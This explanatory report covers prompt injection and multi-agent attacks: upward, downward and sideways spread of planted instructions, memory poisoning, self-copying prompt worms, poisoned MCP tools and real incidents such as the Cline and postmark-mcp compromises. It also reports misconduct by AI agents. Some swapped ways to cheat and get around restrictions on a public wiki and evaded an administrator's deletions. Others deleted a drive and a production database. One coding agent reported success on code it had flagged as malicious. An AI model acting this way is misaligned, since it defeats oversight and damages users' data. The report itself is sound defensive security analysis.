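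The number of attack attempts and the type of agent can matter more than which model is used. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

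The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 also climbs with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, at least one of *n* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for *p* = 0.047 and *n* = 100 is about 99%. The lower reported figure suggests that attacks succeed after a few attempts in some scenarios but still fail after many in others. A firm cannot tell from the average which kind of scenario its own system resembles.

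TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's results also showed low failure rates when attackers typed instructions into the chat and higher rates when the instructions came through tools and outside content. The competition offers a rough comparison for Google's models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had revised those attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, so 16% probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

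### Defences in and around the model

Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a web page or other tool output. They show the model many examples in which a document contains a conflicting instruction, and reward answers that continue the user's task. Google says training on adversarial examples made Gemini 2.5 significantly more resistant to such instructions.

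Such training probably explains much of the recent progress, although outsiders cannot isolate its effect because developers change many things between models. General ability does not seem to be enough to protect a model, since scores on a difficult science test had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with resistance to attack in the competition. Training against injection does not guarantee resistance either. Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist injection, but it belonged to the group of openly available models that the researchers found generally less robust.

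An easier defence is to mark untrusted text, for instance by putting it between special delimiters and reminding the model not to obey anything inside. But an attacker can imitate the markers, so that the untrusted part appears to end early and a real instruction appears to begin. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks across models, fake delimiters and fake conversation turns were among the most successful techniques, and each worked about 30% of the time.

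Filters examine content before the model acts on it. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may warn the user, leave out the suspicious part or refuse to use any of the content. Syros and colleagues ran nine publicly available filters on what their browsing agents had seen, including 817 views of pages with an injection and 109 clean ones. DataSentinel caught 32% of the injections and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the clean views. An early version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22% and wrongly flagged 1.8%. Another caught 90% but also flagged 98% of the clean views, too many for it to be useful.

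All nine filters had scored almost perfectly in their developers' own evaluations. The researchers applied them only after MUZZLE had generated its attacks, so the attacks were not designed to evade them. Some filters did better when they received the injected text without the surrounding page, which suggests that ordinary web content can make an injection harder to detect.

False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from these percentages, because hostile pages are rare. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection and a filter wrongly flags 1.8% of clean pages, it will raise about 1,800 false alarms for each hostile page it examines. The filter may miss that page anyway, and people would soon stop reading its warnings.

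Combining defences works better. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who wrote that the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 falls to about zero when the company adds injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode to the model's training. That is much lower than the rates of early 2026.

### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, a result of zero would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Attackers do not sample at random, but look for cases that the test left out and can keep using the ones that work. Some of the 12 defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke had attack success rates of zero in earlier tests. Google similarly found that adaptive attacks made baseline defences ineffective on its own models,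 as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

The risk also depends on who is attacking. If an agent read pages at random and obeyed injections as often as the models in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment, it would follow one roughly every six or seven million pages, and most of those injections would be harmless. The joinery firm's merchant poses a much greater risk, because the web agent visits the merchant's page on every price check and the merchant can revise the text after each failure.

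The laboratories differ in how confident they sound about solving prompt injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, while Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune within Anthropic's own software. Google DeepMind expects robustness to require "defenses in depth" across the model, the application and the hardware, according to a statement quoted in The Hacker News. Anthropic's best figures also come from several layers of defense working together, so a firm that connects the same model to its own tools cannot assume it will get the same protection.

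## How an attack passes from one agent to another

The joinery firm's web agent cannot open a contract or send an email, so a merchant who takes it over controls little more than a search tool. To steal anything of value, the merchant needs the other agents, and can reach them only through the web agent's reports to the orchestrator. This route works better than it should because agents tend to give text more authority when it comes from another agent.

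### Why a relayed message gains authority

A sub-agent treats its caller as its user, so the mail agent takes an address in the orchestrator's message as part of a genuine request, even if the address came from a merchant's website. Training against prompt injection may not help, because the instruction arrives through the same channel as a legitimate one.

The orchestrator gives a subagent's report more authority because it assigned the work. The software may label the report as tool output, and a well-trained orchestrator will be less likely to follow commands in it. But the orchestrator still needs the report to choose its next step, which depends on whether a page loaded, a login failed or a file would not open. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls such status reports metadata, to distinguish them from the data the user wanted.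 An attacker who fakes them can change the orchestrator's plan without giving it a command.

Text that one agent treated as untrusted can reach the next as a trusted instruction. This is called boundary laundering. The merchant's text can go up from the web agent to the orchestrator, and down from the orchestrator to the files and mail agents. It can also go sideways between sub-agents, through a store that one writes to and another reads. The firm's basic system has no such store, because its files agent can only read the shared drive.

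### Upward, through a false error

Suppose the merchant's page claims that trade prices are open only to existing customers, who must first confirm their current contract by email. The web agent can pass the attack on without obeying any instruction, just by accurately reporting that the site showed no price and gave this reason. The orchestrator then has a reason to confirm the contract so that it can fulfil the owner's request, and it has two other agents that can do this.

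Triedman and colleagues tested this kind of attack on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The user asked the system to look at a web page. In most of the tests, the page led the agents to download a file, and a false error message said they had to run the file before they could read it. The attacker's goal was a reverse shell, a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. Across five ways of organising the agents, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged over the models. Simple averages of the paper's per-model rates are higher, at 49% to 77%, and the rates for individual combinations of model and agent organisation ranged from 2% to 100%.

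The models' safeguards did not protect the systems built on them. GPT-4o never opened a reverse shell when a user asked for one directly, but systems running on it did so in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the attacker's code as malicious and put warnings in it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the coding agent to run the code.

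This attack seems to be a form of indirect prompt injection, because it plants text in content that an agent reads. Triedman and colleagues regard it as a new class because three older injection templates worked at most 1% of the time on the same systems, but a real attacker would have revised templates that kept failing. The comparison does show that a false error message can succeed where an explicit command fails.

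GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the main models in these tests, date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. But more capable models aren't necessarily less vulnerable. In CrewAI tests of a web page designed to steal personal data, the attack succeeded 27% of the time with GPT-4o in every role and 3% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The theft took several steps, which GPT-4o probably completed more reliably.

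### Downward, through a plain request

Once the orchestrator has accepted the merchant's condition, it can simply tell the mail agent to send the contracts to a given address. The mail agent doesn't see the pretext or the odd web page, so it has less evidence of an attack than any other agent in the chain.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models, all from July 2025 or earlier, on attacks that tried to make an agent install malware. They delivered the malicious text in three ways:

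- A user typed it to an agent that could run commands, and 17 of the 18 models installed the malware at least once.
- An agent that could run commands found it hidden in a document, and 15 models did so.
- An agent without that ability found it in a document and asked a second agent to run the command, and all 18 did so.

The paper's figures for these results, 94.4%, 83.3% and 100%, are the shares of models that failed at least once in up to 18 attempts, not attack success rates. A fairer comparison uses the single most effective prompt for each attack. That prompt worked on 78% of models when one agent both read the document and ran commands, and on all models when there were two agents.

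Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models refused the hidden command when they were the only agent, but carried it out in the two-agent version. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. However, the user's version of the attack also came with an urgent, manipulative message, while the second agent received only the command and had the role of running what it received. The second agent may have obeyed because the manipulative message was missing, regardless of who sent the command. The result is the same for the joinery firm, since an orchestrator's summary removes that message anyway.

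The attack's success depends heavily on what the second agent's tools can do. The researchers repeated the attack on three models with a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. The two-agent attack failed every time, because the second agent took the computer's address from the message and dropped the rest. The attack still worked on a lone agent with the same tool. When the researchers used a file-search program that can also start other programs, the two-agent attack worked again on all three models.

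### Up and down in one attack

OMNI-LEAK combines both routes. Naik and colleagues built an orchestrator with two sub-agents, one that queries a staff database and one that sends emails. The database had a public table and a private table of social security numbers that only privileged users could access. The attacker lacked this access but could write a department name in the public table, and put the injection there. The injection had no effect until a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent then read the injection, fetched the private numbers and returned them with an instruction to forward them. The orchestrator passed both to the email agent, which sent the numbers to the attacker.

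This is a confused deputy problem spread across three agents. The access controls worked as intended, because the person whose session fetched the data was authorised to access it.

The researchers ran 3,000 attacks on each of five models from 2025. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 7 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. o4-mini leaked them once in all its runs, when the attacker knew how the database was organised, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. Even a low rate matters in a system that people use all day. If one query in 500 causes a leak, a company whose 100 employees each ask one question a day has about a 63% chance of a leak within five days.

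The researchers also compared a lone database agent with the same agent behind an orchestrator. Here the attacker wanted the private numbers copied into the public table, so neither version needed an email agent. The figures are user queries per successful attack, with the range covering three sizes of database:

| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12–42 | 8–13 |
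| GPT-4.1 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23–39 | 24–62 |
| o4-mini | 250 or more | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | 78–500 |

Adding an orchestrator made GPT-4.1 roughly three to five times easier to attack and led to Claude Sonnet 4's first failures, though Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly safer. Each of Claude's highest figures reflects only one successful attack. Still, testing an agent alone is a weak guide to how it will behave inside a larger system.

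A strong orchestrator can still be attacked through weaker sub-agents. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the sub-agents, the email attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. It succeeded once in every 4 to 9 when GPT-4.1-mini filled every role, and never when Claude did. In the mixed system, GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the injection before passing it to Claude, which removed the signs that Claude would have noticed. The system was much safer with Claude as the sub-agents and GPT-4.1-mini as orchestrator, where the attack succeeded at most once in 84 queries. A firm that can afford only one strong model should therefore consider using it for the agents that read untrusted text.

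### Whose report the orchestrator believes

The joinery firm might add a second web agent to check the first one's prices. The orchestrator would then have to decide which agent's output to accept. It would have some information about each agent, including its name and perhaps its model.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied how such labels affect that decision. Their benchmark has 1,890 tasks, each with an orchestrator and four sub-agents, one of which has a harmful private goal. They tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three harnesses (the software that runs an agent's loop and passes its messages). The models include GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, so these results are much more current than the other results.

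In runs where another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice 72.0% of the time on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100.0%. Most runs had no contradiction. The risky sub-agent kept its authority after being contradicted in 760 of the 27,826 valid runs.

Sub-agents' labels strongly affected which answers the orchestrator obtained. It obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels truthfully showed whether each sub-agent belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the researchers swapped the labels. The risky answer determined the final action in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with swapped labels, a much smaller increase. In the paper's worked examples, the mix of models changed along with the label, so part of the difference may come from the models themselves.

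Asking more sub-agents helped only a little. When all four reported, the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice about half as often, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by five percentage points. Timing mattered more. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks where the orchestrator corrected itself before its first action, and in 56.5% where it did so afterwards. For the joinery firm, a second price check would help little if it came back after the email was sent.

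As a remedy, Mao and colleagues tried proving that the labels were genuine. They tested this with one model, MiniMax-M3, and final harm rose in all three harnesses. A verified label makes a sub-agent more credible, but the sub-agent may still be wrong or compromised. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses, so hiding them is at most a partial fix.

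### Sideways, through shared memory

Suppose the firm now adds a notes file so that staff don't have to repeat their preferences. Every agent reads it at the start of a job and can add useful facts. One day a merchant's page lists a new address for contract queries, and the web agent writes it in the file. A month later the owner asks the system to send the merchants their renewal terms. The mail agent reads the notes and sends that merchant's terms to the planted address, although no agent has visited the merchant's site that day.

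This is memory poisoning. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe it as a sequence of three events:

*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*

Here *W* is a write of attacker-influenced content to a store *f*, *R* is a later read that adds the content to a model's context, *A* is a high-risk action, and ≺ means "comes before". The store can be a memory file, a task list, a cached summary or a chat log. Any amount of harmless work may happen between the steps.

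The formula also explains why ordinary file permissions give so little protection. Traditional security treats writing as the main danger to a system's integrity, and reading mostly as a danger to secrecy. But a poisoned note can change the next decision of an agent that reads it, so reading can threaten integrity too. Permissions did not stop the attack in the joinery firm's case because every agent was allowed to do what it did.

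Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for stores of this kind and found 31 in three open-source agent frameworks. The frameworks load 26 of them into the user's part of the prompt and the other five into the operator's part. Agents followed planted text more often when it arrived in the user's part. The paper describes compliance only as "high" or "lower" and leaves detailed measurements to a later version.

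Scheduled task lists are especially useful to an attacker. Some agents check one for work at regular intervals, so text planted there re-enters their context without anyone prompting them.

Agents from different runs can share a store that none of their operators provided. In 2026 researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. When the site's administrator began deleting these pages in alphabetical order, an agent directed the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". No outsider had planted instructions, so this wasn't a prompt injection attack, but an attacker who found such a page could have planted some,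 because anyone could edit it.

### Prompts that copy themselves

An injection can also include an instruction for the agent to repeat the injection in whatever it writes next. If another agent reads that output and also follows the instruction, the text spreads like a computer worm, without further help from the attacker.

Researchers first demonstrated attacks spreading between agents in 2024. Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, a prompt that spread through a simulated company email system where each mailbox had an AI assistant that drew on earlier emails. According to Triedman and colleagues, the prompt also extracted confidential data, but its success depended on the model and on how the assistant retrieved old emails. In *Prompt Infection*, published the same year, Lee and Tiwari spread a prompt among cooperating agents and reported harmful actions in over 80% of cases with GPT-4o.

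In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked real software instead of simulated assistants. Their targets were unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations, running on an isolated network. OpenClaw loads a file of operating rules at the start of every session. The worm got an agent to add two entries to this file. One ran the attacker's task at each start, and the other passed the worm on whenever the agent posted in a shared channel. A trial counted as a success only if the worm survived, ran its task and spread.

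It did all three in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, with up to three attempts per trial. The models were current in early 2026, but none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The worm could travel in three forms, and the researchers also measured how far each got along a chain of up to five agents:

| How the worm travels | Success in a single trial | Average chain length | Success at each step of the chain |
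|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Message from agent to agent | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

The chain tests used MiniMax-M2.5, the easiest of the five models to infect. A message weakens as it passes along the chain because each agent rewrites it, while a link or an add-on stays the same. After a few steps, a "coordinator directive" had become a "peer suggestion". This rewriting gives some natural protection against worms that travel as plain text, although Zha and Wang have since used an automated search to find wording that survives summaries.

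Kimi-K2.5 often accepted the worm into its rules and then refused to run the attacker's command the next time it started. Some agents that refused the command still passed the worm on. In 90 further trials, no agent removed the worm from its own file, even after five restarts.

Zhang and colleagues predict that such a worm could infect most OpenClaw installations within a few rounds of contact. If an infected agent reaches *k* new agents and infects each with probability *s*, it causes *k* × *s* new infections on average, and the worm spreads as long as that number is above one. They assume *k* = 5 per round, which gives 2.0 for the most resistant model and 4.2 for the least. The forecast depends on that assumption, but nobody has measured how many new agents a typical installation meets, and real installations do not mix evenly. At Kimi-K2.5's rate, the worm would die out if each infected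 agent reached fewer than 2.5 new agents before someone removed the infection. OpenClaw's own sandbox setting stopped the worm entirely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

More recent models are also vulnerable in simulation. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had discovered prompt injections that copy themselves. The agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools and plans to train future models against such injections.

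There seems to be no confirmed case yet of a self-copying prompt spreading among real users' agents. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), Miessler suggested that attackers may be waiting until enough people let an AI read their email. That is speculation, but the incentive is plausible, since defenders would learn from an early worm how to stop the next one.

Some news stories about "AI worms" are about programs that break into computers, rather than prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such program, which used a language model to work out how to break into each new computer. On a deliberately vulnerable laboratory network of 33 machines, it copied itself to 20.4 of them on average in seven days. Patches and network barriers stop this kind of program because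 it needs flaws in ordinary software, whereas a self-copying prompt needs only agents that read each other's text, and there may be no flaw to patch.

### When the other agent belongs to someone else

So far the joinery firm has decided which agents exist, what tools they have and what they remember. If a merchant replaces its sales inbox with an agent that answers price enquiries, the firm's mail agent will exchange messages with that agent. Neither company can inspect or configure the other's system.

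Requests now trace back to two human users who want different prices. The merchant's agent is neither the mail agent's user nor a sub-agent working for the firm, so its messages deserve no more trust than the merchant's web page. But because they arrive in a conversation, often in answer to a question, an agent can easily treat them as the result of work it delegated.

Many agent frameworks were designed for a single owner. As Zha and Wang point out, a personal assistant can reasonably trust its message channel if only its owner writes there. But people then add the assistant to group chats, where anyone, including other agents, can address it. In Zha and Wang's tests, planted text crossed three links between agents on different frameworks without the attacker adapting it to each framework. Agents with few permissions also got more powerful agents to act for them.

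Agents from different organisations need a way to recognise each other. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a shared standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" describing its identity and abilities. Mao and colleagues cite experiments in which forged cards led systems to choose the wrong agent. A digital signature could prove that a card belongs to a merchant, but the merchant's honest agent could still pass on malicious instructions it had read in a customer's email. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) describes this danger for agents connected through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking agents to outside services. A malicious request can be passed on in the name of a trusted assistant.

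The firm is also exposed to the weaknesses of the merchant's model, which it didn't choose. A cheap model may paraphrase an injection into something that looks harmless, as GPT-4.1-mini did for Claude Sonnet 4. Labels that mark data as untrusted help only if the merchant's software preserves them. The firm probably won't see the merchant's logs after an incident, so it may never learn where a bad instruction came from.

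Cleaning up is also harder, because the firm can reset its own agents and still receive the same text in the merchant's next message. In Zhang and colleagues' model, between 37% and 58% of agents stayed infected even if operators cleaned half of all infected agents every round. Those figures depend on the same assumption about contacts, but reinfection would be a problem at lower rates too.

The firm still controls what its own agents do with a message. It can let the merchant's agent supply a price and a delivery date, and have ordinary software reject anything else. A reply then couldn't change who receives the firm's contracts, though the price could still be false. Protections that rely on the merchant, such as keeping logs or reporting an infection, need an agreement between the two companies, which the firm can't enforce technically.

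## How legitimate tools are turned to harmful ends

Planted text does damage only when an agent acts on it, usually by calling a tool, and the damaging call tends to look ordinary. When the joinery firm's mail agent sends contracts to an address that a merchant planted, it is sending email from the firm's own account, as it was set up to do.

Tool misuse is an authorised call made for the wrong party or purpose. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the security nonprofit OWASP, describes attackers who manipulate agents into abusing their tools while "operating within authorized permissions". The definition in OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents, as quoted by Resilient Cyber, is broad enough to cover misuse with no attacker involved.

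Ordinary access control checks whether an account may perform an operation on an object. The mail agent's account may send email, so the mail server accepts its messages to the bookkeeper and to a stranger alike. The server cannot distinguish them because it receives no information about who wanted each email sent or why. This is the confused deputy problem again. Agent frameworks add gates that control which tools an agent has. Such a gate can give the mail agent a send function, but it does not establish that the owner wanted a particular email. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites Zuvic's argument that developers routinely mistake these gates for authorisation checks.

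### Data sent through an allowed channel

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a tool that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark, had been stealing users' messages. The tool was a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to the developer's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records the same change. The assistant requested the correct email to the correct recipient and the tool reported success, so a review of the assistant's conversation would have found nothing wrong.

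The attack affected real users, but nobody knows how many. Koi suggested that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the attacker. It based this on 1,500 weekly downloads, guessing that a fifth were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, and told users to remove it, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

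### Unwanted changes and payments

Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* reports that in December 2025 a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and it deleted the entire D: drive. No attacker was involved. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. If a freeze is only an instruction, the agent still has permission to delete data.

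An attacker can deliberately turn an agent's tools to destructive use. OWASP (2025) gives the compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, as an example. Amazon Q had more than 950,000 installations, but that figure indicates the attack's maximum reach, not the number of victims. The evidence for misuse of payment tools is weaker, because the agents that paid a fake licence fee in Zscaler's test had no real money to spend.

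### Code from a fetched source

Many coding agents are allowed to run certain "safe" commands without asking. In October 2025 Will Vandevanter of the security firm Trail of Bits showed that this is less secure than it seems, because the agents checked only a command's name and ignored its options, which can make a harmless command start another program. Becca Lynch of NVIDIA demonstrated a different attack on the code editor Cursor with automatic running switched on. A proposed change to a project added a poisoned package to its list of required software, and the agent installed the package, which ran the attacker's code. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes both demonstrations. It also mentions a related flaw in Claude Code, since patched, that allowed a malicious command to be hidden inside a permitted one.

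The coding tool Cline was attacked in February 2026. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company had set up a Claude agent two months earlier to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. It had few permissions on GitHub, but its workflow shared a cache of stored files with the workflow that published new releases. An attacker could plant an instruction in a report's title, get the agent to run code, and leave altered files in the cache. The release workflow would then load those files with access to the keys for publishing Cline's software.

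The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January, but Cline did not act on the report until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes but then deleted the wrong publishing token, leaving the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent. This version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a count of roughly 4,000 downloads. According to a statement in the AI Incident Database, Khan had tested his attack only on a copy of Cline's repository, so his test was separate from the later attack.

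Cline called the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That seems too generous, because users got an agent they hadn't asked for, with broad access to their computers, and Zhang and colleagues' worm spread through the same software under its ordinary settings. Cline has since stopped using AI to sort bugs, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proof of which workflow built each release.

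### Harmless calls in a harmful order

Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied tool calls that do harm only in combination in *STAC*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to delete all ZIP files to free up space. The last step deletes the only remaining copy. A system that judges each call alone will allow the whole sequence if it allows every call in it, even when their combined effect is harmful.

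The researchers built 483 such cases of two to six calls each. Eight models from 2025 or earlier completed the harmful last step 91.2% of the time on average, given up to three attempts. However, the attacker was the user, knew the system's tools and data in advance, and supplied an invented history in which the agent had already carried out the earlier steps, so the agents under test decided only on the last one. The researchers also tried the final request without the history in 390 of the cases, and it succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% with the history. The history made the attacks more successful, but most of them might have worked without it.

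The attack's success rate fell to 35.5% in a test on 32 tasks and one model, GPT-4.1, where the attacker used real tool servers and had to discover what was on them. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits before each call lowered the attack's initial success rate from 87.4% to 58.6%, but two more attempts brought it back to 86.7%.

Li and colleagues tested single agents. In an orchestrated system, the three requests might go to three sub-agents, none of which would see the others' calls. Software that records all the actions in a session, as in *Bounded Agents*, can stop a combination that someone has forbidden in advance.

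### Tools that mislead the model

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 so that any application could connect to tools written by anyone. When an application connects to an MCP server, the server sends the names of its tools and a plain-language description of each. *MCPTox* (2025) explains that the application loads these into the model's context because the model needs them to choose a tool. A stranger's text can therefore reach the model before the user has asked for anything, sometimes in the system prompt, alongside the operator's instructions.

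*MCP-DPT* (2026) catalogues the ways to exploit this, including:

- **Tool poisoning:** the description contains instructions to the model.
- **Preference manipulation:** the description promotes the tool, for example as "recommended for all tasks", so that the model picks it over safer ones.
- **Name squatting:** the tool's name is the same as a trusted tool's, or nearly so.
- **Rug pull:** the tool turns malicious in an update, after people have come to trust it.

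A poisoned tool can do harm without running, because its description can change how the model uses other tools. In April 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a "random fact of the day" server connected to the same agent as a legitimate WhatsApp server. The fact server later replaced its tool description with instructions to send the user's chat history to the attacker's number. The agent sent the messages through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

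*MCPTox* tested poisoned descriptions with tools from 45 real servers. The highest success rate was over 72%, and no model refused more than 3% of the time. Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. None of the applications tested in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) verified the descriptions, so the outcome depended mostly on the model. False error messages from a tool worked more often than poisoned descriptions, which fits what Triedman and colleagues found with web pages.

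Human review can fail too. Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but still reach the model, so a person may approve a harmless-looking description that contains hidden instructions. A reviewer who reads only descriptions will also miss malicious code in the tool itself. *MalTool* (2026) used a language model to write tools containing such code and sorted their effects into stealing data, corrupting it and making systems unavailable. Once an agent calls a malicious tool, the tool's code generally runs automatically. In a test on one small model, *SEAL* (2026) found that harm followed almost every time the model chose the malicious tool.

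Criminals have started using these methods. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security found in August 2026. An MCP server offered two plain tools for formatting and summarising text. After a user's agent had called them three times, the server began sending tool descriptions that told the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide the search from the user. A quick security check would probably stop before the third call and find nothing.

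One GitHub account tried to spread the server by proposing 23 changes to other people's projects in 74 minutes. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, maintainers had closed 19, four were still open, and GitHub showed none as merged. Fogel named no confirmed victims. He advises makers of MCP applications to store a fingerprint of each tool's description when the user approves it, and to ask again if the description changes. That check would catch this server, but it would have missed postmark-mcp, where the theft was in the code.

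### A forged click

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic assistant that works in the user's browser, where the user is usually logged in to email and other accounts. In April 2026, LayerX disclosed a flaw in it called ClaudeBleed. CPO Magazine reported that another browser extension, even one with no special permissions, could run a script on claude.ai and give the assistant instructions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

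In July Manifold Security showed that a script could still start any of the browser assistant's nine tasks, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this by examining the extension's code. The assistant started a task when the user clicked a certain button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the assistant did not check that record. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

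The attack works only if the user has installed another extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. In the default mode, the user must also approve the task before the assistant reads anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity in this mode at 7.7 out of 10. It raised the rating to 9.6 for "Act without asking" mode because the task then runs silently. The choice of model made no difference. Training against prompt injection is also unlikely to help, because Anthropic itself wrote the prompt.

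Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report, saying that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". The ClaudeBleed report was marked resolved by 9 June, but the version current on 14 July still accepted forged clicks. Manifold also found that a setting in the address of the assistant's side panel could switch off all approval. Anthropic closed that report too, because only the extension can set the address. Another bug could let an attacker set it and remove the approval step from the forged click.

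Manifold's work was a demonstration. In late August, Anthropic took the extension out of beta for all paying customers, with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Defences that scan for hostile text do not address false clicks.

### How delegation spreads authority

The forged click was dangerous because the assistant inherited the user's logins. An orchestrator inherits authority in a similar way from its sub-agents. If agent *i* has the set of rights *R*ᵢ, someone who can steer the orchestrator may be able to use anything in *R*₁ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ. If the task needs only the rights in *N*, the rest is unnecessary risk:

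(*R*₁ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ) \ *N*

To compare oak prices, the joinery firm's system needs to read three contracts and email one bookkeeper. But the files agent can also read payroll and every client's records, and the mail agent can write to anyone. Two-agent tests by Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controls only the web agent may be able to use both agents' permissions.

A service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, can make this worse. Suppose the files agent uses one such account for all twelve staff. The account can open the payroll because the bookkeeper sometimes needs it, so an apprentice could find out what everyone earns by asking the assistant. The drive would allow the request because the account has permission, and its log wouldn't show who had asked. OWASP warns that service accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session,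 and that agents can inherit excessive permissions from either the account or the session.

Credentials can also leak out of the system. In a December 2025 demonstration, Aikido Security hid instructions in a bug report on the repository for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The agent that processed the report ran commands that revealed the repository's access keys. Google patched the flaw within four days.

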